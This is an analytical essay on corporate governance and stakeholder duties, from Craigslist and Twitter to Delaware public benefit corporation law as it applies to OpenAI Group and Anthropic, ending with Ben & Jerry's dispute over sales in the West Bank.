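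Craig Newmark, the founder of the American classified advertising site Craigslist, ended up in a similar dispute ninety years later. He and his chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran the site largely as a community service, with about 34 employees. They charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4 percent of the company in a deal that paid the two men $8 million each and expressly allowed eBay to compete with Craigslist. When eBay launched a rival site in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster asked it to sell its shares, and it refused.

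They then took three measures against eBay. They adopted a "poison pill", which makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to buy more than a set amount of a company's stock. They put the three board seats up for election in different years, so that eBay could no longer fill one by itself. And they offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9 percent. When eBay sued, they said the pill would protect Craigslist's public-service culture from a future owner after they died.

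Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, cancelled the pill and the share offer but left the new election rules in place. He admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but held that because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for all its shareholders. He also found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing, and that they had invented a distinctive "culture" for the trial.

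Craigslist's dispute with eBay gives critics of stakeholder governance a very good example of managers presenting a grudge as public service. But the excuse failed, largely because Delaware judges examine takeover defences more closely than ordinary business decisions. Directors have to show that they saw a real threat and responded in proportion, and Chandler heard nine days of evidence on whether they had. He ordered no change to the free listings, which were the more expensive part of the mission. He noted that Newmark and Buckmaster could preserve the site's character for as long as they held a majority of the shares. eBay sold its stake back to Craigslist in 2015.

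### Danone's chief executive and Twitter's staff

A mission did not protect Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive of the French food company Danone, from dismissal. In June 2020 shareholders voted by more than 99 percent to make Danone an *entreprise à mission*, a status that French law had introduced a year earlier for companies that write social and environmental goals into their articles. Faber told shareholders that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. Danone's shares lost more than a quarter of their value that year, as the pandemic closed restaurants that sold its bottled water. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, then campaigned for new leadership, although Artisan owned only about 3 percent of the company, and the board dismissed Faber in March 2021.

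Bluebell complained that Faber had not struck the right balance between shareholder value and sustainability. Nobody had to prove this in court, because Danone's shareholders elect its directors and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. French law provides some checks on the mission. A committee must report on it, an independent body must verify the company's progress, and if the company falls short, anyone with an interest can ask a court to remove its title as a mission-driven company. But none of these checks gave anyone a say in who ran Danone. The company kept its mission after Faber left, so investors had removed him without having to argue against his goals.

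Twitter's directors served their shareholders well but left the buyer to decide how everyone else would be treated. Twitter had promised employees on its careers page, "no worries, we got you". In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to pay $54.20 a share, 38 percent more than the price before news of his interest. Technology shares then fell, and he tried to withdraw. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and he agreed to do so shortly before the trial.

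*How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) calculates that shareholders other than Musk made about $10.3 billion from the sale of Twitter. Four top executives received about $215 million from their shares and payouts, and the outside directors received about $93 million. The sale agreement gave employees no extra protection against losing their jobs and barred Twitter from promising them any before the sale closed. Musk dismissed about half of the 7,500 employees a week after taking over, and about 1,800 remained four months after the sale.

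Stavros Gadinis thought that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer. Bebchuk and colleagues disagree, saying that until the directors signed, Delaware law left them free to keep their poison pill and insist on terms for the staff. Paying $50,000 to each of the first 3,700 people dismissed would have cost $185 million, or 1.8 percent of what the other shareholders gained. Gadinis may be right that no board could realistically have turned down so much money, but a concession of that size would hardly have stopped the deal.

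Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that corporate mission statements are mostly for show. Hinks (2023), in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale ‘overstated’*, reported that other experts thought Bebchuk and colleagues were reading too much into a single sale, Twitter's. These experts argued that stakeholder governance will always come second while the law puts shareholders first. Their reply seems fair, because Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation that had made its staff some promises, and its sale is weak evidence about companies that give real power to somebody other than shareholders.

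### Meta and its two kinds of shareholder

Shareholder primacy is also narrower than it sounds. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors for neglecting investors who own shares in many companies. Institutions, most of them widely diversified, owned about three-quarters of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie argued that Meta had raised its profits by harming teenagers' mental health and spreading false information about vaccines, and that this damaged the wider economy on which such investors depend. If Meta made an extra $10 billion in a way that cost the other listed companies $15 billion, a fund that owned 5 percent of every listed company would gain $500 million from its Meta shares and lose $750 million on the rest.

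In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) assumed that the factual allegations were true and still dismissed the case. He held that directors must seek the long-term value of their own company for its shareholders as investors in that company, and owe no duty to protect those shareholders' other investments. Laster took seriously the harm that companies do to outsiders, but he thought state company law was a poor tool for preventing it. In his view, legislators should regulate the harm, and Delaware would support them by treating directors who knowingly break the law for profit as disloyal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) called the result unsurprising but raised the concern that the opinion's broad wording cast doubt on what boards may do voluntarily.

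The ruling is probably good law, and diversified investors would make poor representatives of the public anyway. In an example Laster borrows from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, someone with shares in every firm in an industry may gain if the firms produce less and charge more. But the decision weakens a common argument for shareholder primacy, that it at least makes managers serve the owners, because Meta's directors could do everything this duty requires and still leave most of their shareholders poorer.

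Those shareholders could not vote the directors out, either. Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, and according to McRitchie's complaint, he owned 13.6 percent of the company. That would give him about 61 percent of the votes if everybody else had one vote per share. A 2019 proposal to replace him with an independent chairman failed, although by campaigners' count outside investors cast about two-thirds of their votes for it.

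In 2022 Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value while Zuckerberg was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Zuckerberg, who held most of the votes, remained chairman and chief executive. Faber had lost both jobs at Danone, a company with a formal social mission, after a much smaller fall in its share price. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that whether a chief executive can be removed depends much more on who holds the votes than on the company's stated purpose.

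Shareholders can still sue a founder who holds voting control. In July 2025 Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a derivative suit on the second day of the trial. The shareholders had sought $8 billion, accusing the defendants of letting Facebook violate a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. They relied on a specific obligation that a regulator had imposed, whereas McRitchie asked the court to create a new one. This gives some support to Laster's view that company law works best when another law already defines what the company must not do.

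### What directors do with permission

More than thirty American states have passed "constituency statutes", which let directors consider employees, suppliers and communities when deciding whether to sell a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) treats these laws as a large experiment in stakeholder governance. It covers every deal from 2000 to 2019 in which a private equity firm bought a sizeable public company incorporated in a state with such a law, a total of 110 deals in 17 states. Private equity firms have strong incentives to cut costs, so directors who cared about their staff had good reason to ask for protection.

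The directors negotiated large gains for shareholders, and often extra payments or a promise of continued employment for the executives, but generally nothing for anyone else. Agenda (2020) reported, from an early version of the study, that in 95 percent of the deals the directors had negotiated no limits on the buyer's freedom to fire employees. The few protections in the agreements were mostly cosmetic. The same three scholars later found much the same pattern in more than 120 acquisitions from the first two years of the pandemic.

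This is strong evidence that permission alone does little for workers, though it is slightly weaker than it looks. The sample contains only companies whose boards agreed to sell, so it leaves out any whose directors turned a private equity firm away because they feared for their staff. A sale is also an unusually severe test, because many directors are about to leave and no longer need the staff's goodwill. The laws were also weak. ProMarket's *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained* (2020) points out that the groups they were meant to help had no right to enforce them, although some employees and suppliers already had contracts that entitled them to compensation.

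Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk studied the same kind of law and found a benefit. *The Impact of Stakeholder Orientation on Innovation* (2016) compares companies incorporated in states that passed a constituency statute with companies incorporated elsewhere, before and after the statute passed. The number of patents rose by roughly 6 percent more where a statute applied, and later inventors cited the patents more often. They suggest that managers who feel free to consider employees allow more experiments, which makes employees more productive inventors.

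The two findings are compatible, since a company can treat its engineers better for years and still fail to protect them when it is sold. But more patents may also benefit shareholders, so they are not evidence that directors put anyone else first. The effect of these statutes is also hard to isolate, because states often passed them alongside other laws that made takeovers harder. When Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) re-examined nine earlier studies of state takeover laws and allowed for such complications, the conclusions changed substantially. The patent result is a reason to doubt that wider discretion always makes managers lazy, but it is weak support for any broader conclusion.

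The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement committed companies to even less than these laws did. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the signatories who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that replied, 47 said the chief executive had approved it without a board vote. In a follow-up, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), the two scholars read the governance documents of more than a hundred signatories. Companies that had revised their guidelines mostly kept language that put shareholders first. When some shareholders asked how their company would carry out the statement's promise, most of the boards replied that it required no changes.

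*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, found that signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in the same industries. The finding is better evidence about who signed than about what signing did, but it weakens any defence that these companies already treated their workers and neighbours well. The statement had named no standard by which anyone could check that claim.

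### Workers with seats on the board

In many German joint-stock companies, workers elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers, so these workers do not have to rely on directors' goodwill. Until 1994 most joint-stock companies had to reserve a third of the board's seats for workers, however small the company was. A reform then lifted this requirement for companies with fewer than 500 employees that incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, while older companies had to keep their worker directors.

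In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies that had incorporated shortly before this cut-off with those that had done so shortly after. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so lasting differences between them were probably due to the worker directors. As a check, they looked for similar differences among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

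Easterbrook and Fischel's argument about two masters implies that companies with worker directors should have trouble. Economists worried more specifically that owners would stop investing if workers could use their seats to claim the returns. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found no sign of this. If anything, companies with worker directors invested more. Giving workers a third of the seats seems to have done shareholders little harm. But the workers did not get higher wages or a larger share of what the company earned.

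Shareholders' directors can always outvote worker directors who hold only a third of the seats. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half of the seats, but the chairman, whom shareholders can in effect choose, has a casting vote. E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider (2018) found that when an industry ran into trouble, companies with equally divided boards protected skilled workers against layoffs, but not unskilled workers. In return, the skilled workers accepted wages about 3.3 percent lower. Twitter's employees might have done better with directors of their own, but the German findings indicate that board seats for workers do not help all workers equally.

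Researchers agree less about how shareholders fare when workers hold half of the seats. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) estimated that the stock market valued companies with equal representation 31 percent lower than companies where workers had a third of the seats. Kim, Maug and Schneider found shareholders no better or worse off. Companies with equal representation are much larger and differ in other ways that are hard to adjust for, so neither estimate is as convincing as the comparison around the 1994 reform.

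### What carries over to AI developers

OpenAI Group and Anthropic have avoided Craigslist's legal mistake by being public benefit corporations, which Laster cites as an example of how Delaware law allows a charter to give directors wider duties. Their directors can admit to giving up some profit for the public's sake, while directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must maintain that the sacrifice will eventually benefit shareholders. The Craigslist case is still a warning about motives, because a board could present a personal quarrel as a safety measure just as easily as Newmark and Buckmaster presented theirs as a defense of the company's culture.

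The evidence on company sales applies best to executives and employees who own shares. They would gain from a higher valuation, much as Twitter's executives did, and working on AI doesn't make them immune to that incentive. The evidence applies much less well to Anthropic's trustees, who would gain nothing from a higher valuation.

Unlike AI developers, Ford and Craigslist also didn't need money from their shareholders. Ford could pay for its factories out of sales, and Craigslist had few expenses. Roe argues that companies with large monopoly profits can most easily afford to be generous to groups other than shareholders, because competition leaves most companies little to give away. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely and have relied on outside investors to pay for computing power. Investors can refuse to put in more money even if they have no power over the board.

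None of these disputes involved a board that had to give up a large profit to make a disaster less likely. The parties mostly fought over money, jobs or control, and everyone could see who ended up with them. McRitchie's complaint about harm to society came closest, and the court left that problem to legislators.

The German evidence is the hardest to apply to Anthropic. Worker directors answer to employees, who know whether they still have a job and can elect somebody else next time. Anthropic's trustees have no such electorate, but they choose most of the board, while the German employees choose a third. The German finding of almost no effect is therefore a poor guide to how much the trustees could change, for better or worse.

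## The duty to balance in a public benefit corporation, and who can enforce it

Delaware law lets the directors of OpenAI Group and Anthropic openly give up profit for the public's sake. The eight sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* set out what a PBC's directors owe and who can sue if they don't deliver it. The main provisions are section 362 on the company's purpose, 365 on directors' duties, 366 on reporting and 367 on lawsuits.

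### Three interests and no weights

Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one "specific" public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, usually called its charter. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on some category of people, communities or interests, but it can't simply be enriching shareholders. Despite the word "specific", the section doesn't limit how large the category may be, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both named humanity.

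Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. For an AI developer, the people affected might include its staff, its customers, illustrators who lose commissions and families living beside a new data centre. The section contains no weights, order of priority or method for combining the three.

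Suppose an AI developer's board must decide whether to release a system now or spend three more months testing it. The directors score each option out of ten on each of the three interests, then try two sets of weights. The first set gives each interest a third of the weight, and the second gives shareholders' money a fifth and the other two interests two-fifths each.

| Option | Shareholders' money | People affected | Public benefit | Total, money at a third | Total, money at a fifth |
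| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Delay | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The board releases the system if it gives money a third of the weight and delays it if it gives money a fifth. Either decision is lawful, and section 365 doesn't require the directors to use the same weights in June as in March, or to write any down.

The duty does rule out a few mistakes, but a board with a competent lawyer will avoid them. Directors who never discussed the public benefit would struggle to show that they had made an informed decision about it. A board that announced that it gave no weight to one of the three interests would arguably not be balancing them.

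### How much freedom directors gain

PBC directors meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss likens this test to the business judgment rule. Shareholders can overcome that rule by proving bad faith or waste (a decision so poor that it is irrational), but very few do. A director choosing among the three projects described earlier could pick A or B under either test, but would probably fail both if he picked C for the sake of his own holiday home.

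The PBC form therefore adds little to directors' powers, but gives them more freedom to state their reasons. Directors of an ordinary corporation can also delay a release, and Weiss thinks they could easily believe the delay would pay off, because an unsafe product can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators. Directors of a PBC don't need to believe that. They can record that the delay will cost $500 million, that they never expect to recover the money, and that they think the delay is worth it.

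Section 365 also favours directors by providing that owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. Suppose a director owns a thousandth of a company worth $852 billion, and an early release would raise its value by 5 percent. She would gain about $43 million, and the law would still treat her as disinterested when she weighed the release against the danger to the public. The rule makes sense in an ordinary corporation, where owning stock gives a director the same interests as the stockholders she serves. But a PBC's directors must balance three interests, and stock gives them a personal stake in only one, the stockholders'.

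The other rule limits when directors must pay damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies do so. Under Section 365, unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance properly has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith. So even if shareholders proved that such a director had balanced badly, she would normally pay nothing, though a judge could still order the board to change course.

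### A report that directors mark themselves

Section 366 provides some of the information needed for accountability. At least once every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

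The directors thus set the objectives, choose how to measure progress and judge the results. An AI developer might adopt the objective of advancing safety research, measure it by the number of papers its staff publish, and report a rise from 20 to 30 as a success. Even if the report were accurate, shareholders would not know from it whether the company's products had become more dangerous.

Members of the public have no right to see the statement. The statute allows, but does not require, a charter to make the company publish it, issue it more often or measure itself against an outside standard. OpenAI Group has to publish a report every year only because it agreed to do so in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), part of the deal that allowed its restructuring.

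Many other states have stricter rules that require benefit corporations to publish a yearly report and use an independent standard. But when the law professor Haskell Murray checked on early benefit corporations in 2015, he found that fewer than a tenth had complied. A duty to report also needs someone to check that the reports are published.

### Seventeen billion dollars, or two million

The public cannot enforce the balance either, because a PBC's directors owe the balancing duty to the company and its shareholders. Under section 365, they owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct.

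Most shareholders in a private company can't sue over the balance, because Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own at least 2 percent of the company's shares, alone or together. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, so a 2 percent stake would be worth $17.04 billion. An employee with $5 million of stock would have to sue together with about 3,400 colleagues who each held as much.

OpenAI's largest shareholders easily meet this requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft owned 27 percent of OpenAI Group after the restructuring and the OpenAI Foundation owned 26 percent. However, Microsoft is more likely to complain that the board has made too little money than too much. The Foundation has a duty to the mission, but most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would have to approve a lawsuit against themselves.

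Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, the ownership requirement for plaintiffs becomes 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For any company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is the lower amount.

| Value of company | Stake needed if private | Stake needed if listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
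| $10 billion | $200 million | $2 million |
| $852 billion | $17.04 billion | $2 million |

If OpenAI Group listed at its 2026 valuation, the minimum shareholding needed to sue to enforce the balancing duty would fall by a factor of 8,520, to $2 million. Four hundred people holding $5,000 of stock each could meet that threshold together. Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the lower threshold already applies to suits against its directors.

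This lets many more people sue, but they won't all want the same thing. Section 367 would equally allow a pension fund that feared an AI accident to argue that the directors had neglected the public benefit, and a hedge fund with the same $2 million to argue that they had neglected profit. The hedge fund would have more money at stake.

Plaintiffs who meet that requirement still face the usual obstacles to a derivative suit. They must have owned shares when the board made the decision, so campaigners can't buy stock after a reckless release in order to challenge it. They must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or show that asking would be pointless. To win, they must prove that no sensible person would have approved the decision, or that the directors were uninformed or conflicted. Any damages go to the company.

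According to the online casebook H2O, an ordinary corporation has no minimum stake for a derivative suit, so the owner of a single share can bring one. Delaware's legislators therefore gave PBC directors an extra duty and made it harder to enforce than their existing duties. The 2019 wording, preserved in Justia's *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the ownership threshold only to derivative suits, which left small shareholders some room to sue for their own losses. The present wording closes that possible gap by covering every type of suit about the balance. Other suits remain exempt, so a holder of one share could sue a PBC's directors for, say, selling themselves the company's land at half price.

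Weiss found no report of anyone suing in Delaware to enforce a PBC's mission. As of December 2026, the state's judges had apparently still not ruled on whether a board had balanced the three interests properly. Part of the reason is that most PBCs are small or private. Venture capitalists, who own much of the stock in private technology companies, rarely sue founders, because other founders would then avoid taking their money.

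But the high threshold can't be the whole explanation. Laureate Education, which runs universities, listed its shares as a PBC in 2017, and the insurer Lemonade did so in 2020. For years, investors with $2 million of shares in such companies have been able to sue, yet there has been no ruling. They may have had nothing to complain about, or their lawyers may have told them they would lose under section 365. Either way, Anthropic's listing will probably lead to fewer cases about the public benefit than the lower threshold alone would suggest.

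### OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's

A charter can replace open-ended balancing with a stricter rule, as OpenAI Group's does for safety and security issues. On these issues, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware News (2025) lists this among the commitments that the state's attorney general obtained before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. Five months earlier, Not For Private Gain had warned her that a PBC's default duties would not put the mission first unless the charter changed them.

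The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* explains that OpenAI Group's directors decide for themselves how to balance competing interests on questions other than safety. Anthropic's directors do so on every question, including safety. Anthropic relies instead on how its directors are chosen, with its trust electing most of them.

The difference would affect how each board could use a sales estimate. Suppose each company has a new system with a flaw that might help someone attack a power grid, and an executive emails the directors that fixing it will take three months and cost $4 billion in sales. At Anthropic, the email concerns one of the three interests, so directors who ignored it would be failing to balance. At OpenAI, a director who voted to release the system because of the lost sales would be breaking the charter, and the email could be evidence against her.

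In the terms of the earlier example, this restriction sets the weight on profit to zero for safety decisions, and the directors can't raise it afterwards to justify what they did. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) notes that directors' duties at OpenAI and Anthropic do not stop them from putting the mission above profit. Anthropic's directors may therefore choose safety over money, but the restriction requires OpenAI's directors to do so.

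However, a director can still weigh the money as a means to the mission. The OpenAI Charter, which is separate from the legal charter, anticipates "needing to marshal substantial resources" to fulfil that mission. So the director could reason, perhaps correctly, that without the $4 billion OpenAI would fall behind, a less careful rival would build artificial general intelligence first, and humanity would be worse off. Directors of ordinary companies have long defended gifts to charity as good for profits in the long run, but a judge would find it even harder to test a claim that profits are good for humanity in the long run.

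On safety questions, the words "or any other interest" exclude shareholders' money and, less obviously, the separate interests of people whom the company affects. A town beside a data centre therefore counts only as a small part of humanity. OpenAI's directors are left with the mission, which is the vaguest of the three interests and gives them little guidance about safety in particular. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times over nine tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety.

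Much also depends on which decisions count as safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The release of a dangerous model presumably qualifies. The computing budget for testing it, or a promise to a customer about the release date, could be classified either way, and directors who can classify such a decision as commercial can choose the looser rule. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the group had regretted that the clause did not expressly cover other areas where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying against regulation.

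So the clause restricts the reasons directors may act on much more than the decisions they can reach. It also gives them more freedom from investors, because a shareholder who lost a lot of money from a delay could hardly complain that the board had ignored his interests when the charter had ordered it to. On balance, OpenAI's charter is the stricter of the two, provided somebody with access to the emails checks why the directors voted as they did.

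It is unclear whether a shareholder would need $17 billion of stock to enforce the clause in court. Section 367 covers suits to enforce the balancing duty, and the clause replaces that duty, so a smaller shareholder could argue that no minimum applies. OpenAI might reply that the clause is its version of the balancing duty. An investor could also challenge the clause itself, because section 365 requires directors to balance all three interests and makes no exception for safety. California's memorandum ties the clause to section 141(a), which lets a charter alter how a board runs the company, apparently to guard against this challenge.

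### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Directors have a duty to balance only while their company remains a PBC. Musk formed xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the status. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had given up the status by May 2024. Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission was pending in a California court that month. He had filed it in February and withdrew it in June.

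More than a year passed before the change became widely known. xAI's customers and neighbours had no vote on it, and neither state's law would have required anyone to ask them. Nevada's statute gives shareholders some protection. Like the model law that many states copied, it requires two-thirds of the votes in each class of stock to approve an exit.

Delaware used to have a similar rule. When the legislature created the PBC in 2013, it required two-thirds of the shares to approve giving up PBC status and 90 percent to approve adopting it. If an ordinary corporation became a PBC, shareholders who had not supported the change could make the company buy their shares at a price set by a judge. The legislature lowered the vote for adopting PBC status to two-thirds in 2015 and abolished both special votes in 2020.

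A Delaware company can now give up PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment under section 242. The board must propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. Under the old rule, investors with 34 percent of the votes could block the exit, whereas now a founder with 51 percent and a cooperative board can carry it out. The rule change made it much easier for established companies to become PBCs, as intended, but it also gave outsiders less reason to rely on a commitment that companies can now easily make and withdraw.

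OpenAI Group and Anthropic would find it harder than xAI did to give up PBC status, and the main obstacle would be their mission overseers rather than the PBC statute. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the charter article that contains the mission. At Anthropic, the board would have to propose the charter amendment, and the trust elects most of the board.

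### Whether the form matters

For *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), the law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon read the charters of the most economically significant PBCs. They found that most of the purpose statements were too vague and aspirational to have legal force, and that shareholders kept control much as they do in any corporation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's purpose statements are similarly vague and aspirational.

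Weiss is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks an ordinary corporation can already do nearly everything a PBC can. Its directors can defend caution as good business, its investors can agree in advance not to bring certain claims, and its charter can give an outside body a veto over risky releases. In his view, PBC status adds only "very soft constraints" and gives the public almost no new means of enforcement.

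He also argues that legal freedom may not help directors who need money. Suppose a start-up's product would be worth 5 to society as it stands and 15 with an extra safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product now, without the feature. If the company loses the funding, it will close and society will get nothing. Directors who cared only about society would release the product, because 5 is better than 0. Society loses 10 because of the threat, although the directors are honest, public-spirited and legally free to refuse. If the product were instead worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, they would let the company close, and society would lose 5.

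This example is convincing for companies that depend on a single investor, but less so for companies that several investors are competing to fund. Weiss acknowledges this, noting that investors readily accepted unusual terms from OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years. The argument also concerns bargaining power, so it would apply to any legal form.

The form's defenders put more value on what it permits directors to do. Frederick Alexander, a lawyer who helped draft Delaware's statute, objects that ordinary company law pushes directors to raise their own company's returns even when its shareholders lose more elsewhere, as diversified investors and as citizens. McRitchie made a similar argument in his case against Meta. Directors of a PBC can at least openly take that harm into account.

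The permission probably matters most when a company is for sale. Directors who sell an ordinary Delaware corporation for cash must generally seek the best price for shareholders. They can no longer argue that benefiting others will eventually benefit the shareholders, who will have no stake in the company after the sale. A PBC's directors may accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer. That freedom is valuable for a company that owns dangerous technology, though no court has yet tested its limits.

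Weiss's own argument also supports the form. He warns that directors who misled investors about how they weighed safety against profit could be committing securities fraud. Directors of an ordinary corporation who care about safety for its own sake must therefore either persuade themselves that it is always profitable or admit that it isn't and risk a lawsuit. PBC directors can simply explain their reasons. This gives investors better information about what they are buying, though it doesn't give anyone else a way to object.

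Evidence from investors supports both camps. Michael Dorff, who wrote a guide to becoming a PBC, worked with Davidoff Solomon and another colleague to count 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, most of them by venture capitalists and other typical start-up investors. Weiss compares this with the 50,000 investments that venture capitalists made over the same period, so PBCs remained rare. Still, hundreds of profit-seeking investments show that the form doesn't keep investors away, and defenders can take that as proof that a company can commit to a public benefit and still raise capital. Sceptics can reply that investors don't mind the commitment because it has so little effect on them, which seems the better explanation given how section 365 works.

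In 2020 Alexander and several colleagues also proposed a stronger version, in which the law would require pension funds and other institutional investors to consider the wider effects of the companies they own. This would address Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's objection directly, because shareholders would keep control of PBCs but would have a duty to consider other people when using it. It would do little at a company where the founders hold most of the votes.

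A company can also strengthen its own charter without a change in the law. The statute lets a charter treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages, and require an outside body to certify the company's progress. A charter can also define the benefit more precisely. When the crowdfunding site Kickstarter became a PBC in 2015, its charter promised to give 5 percent of after-tax profit to arts education and groups fighting inequality, and not to use loopholes to cut its taxes. An accountant could easily check the first promise. But an arts charity that never received its share still couldn't sue the directors for failing to balance, because it isn't a shareholder.

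## Boards that investors cannot remove: Ben and Jerry's, and OpenAI in 2023

The public can't sue a public benefit corporation to enforce its mission, so a founder who wants the mission to last may appoint overseers whom investors did not choose and can't easily dismiss. Scholars disagree about how these overseers are likely to fail.

Most commentators expect boards that investors cannot remove to do too little to restrain the pursuit of profit. Tallarita, who had criticized stakeholder governance in work with Bebchuk, wrote after OpenAI's 2023 crisis that AI developers need so much cash that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (2026), call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic", because these directors usually have no shareholders behind them and no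 money to withhold. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will increasingly favor profit, mainly under pressure from staff and suppliers who own shares.

Fried and Reiter accept that overseers may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss these overseers for a bad decision, and no bonus rewards them for a good one, so they may hurt investors and damage their own mission at the same time. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". They say it has happened at the only two companies that combined outside investors with overseers whom those investors had no power to remove. One was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2021, and the other was OpenAI in 2023. (A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can remove its overseers.)

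### The board that Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a special class of stock, and used the company to support causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 the share price had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000.

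To win the founders over, Unilever accepted an unusual board. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, including one for the chief executive, whom it appointed. The other nine went to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only by a majority of the independent directors. Unilever ran the company's finances and operations, while the board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. The board could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity", and it decided how to divide the company's charitable donations.

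Parts of the mission were fairly precise. The governing documents listed eleven priorities, including support for cooperatives and opposition to a growth hormone for dairy cows. They also let the mission evolve, as long as it stayed "nonpartisan" and consistent with the company's history. But the integrity of a brand can mean almost anything, and the independent directors decided what it meant.

The arrangement worked quietly for two decades, though the directors at times considered suing Unilever for breaking the agreement. The company released flavours in support of Barack Obama and action on climate change. According to the directors, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever kept it open after the board objected that closing it would violate the social mission. If that account is right, a board with none of its own money at stake persuaded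 a multinational to give up a saving, which most critics would not have expected.

### Ice cream in the West Bank

An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it beyond Israel's 1967 borders, including in West Bank settlements, and from about 2014 campaigners pressed the company's board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live.

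On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised, against the board's wishes, that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. The company had now said it would leave the West Bank but stay in Israel, which Israeli law made very hard.

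In response to the announcement, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, as did customers in Israel and some Unilever shareholders. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund had been buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott.

Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022, giving him the Israeli business outright, including the West Bank, and the rights to the brand in Hebrew and Arabic. Zinger had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence. He could now sell the ice cream indefinitely, and the directors who had tried to stop the sales no longer had the power to do so.

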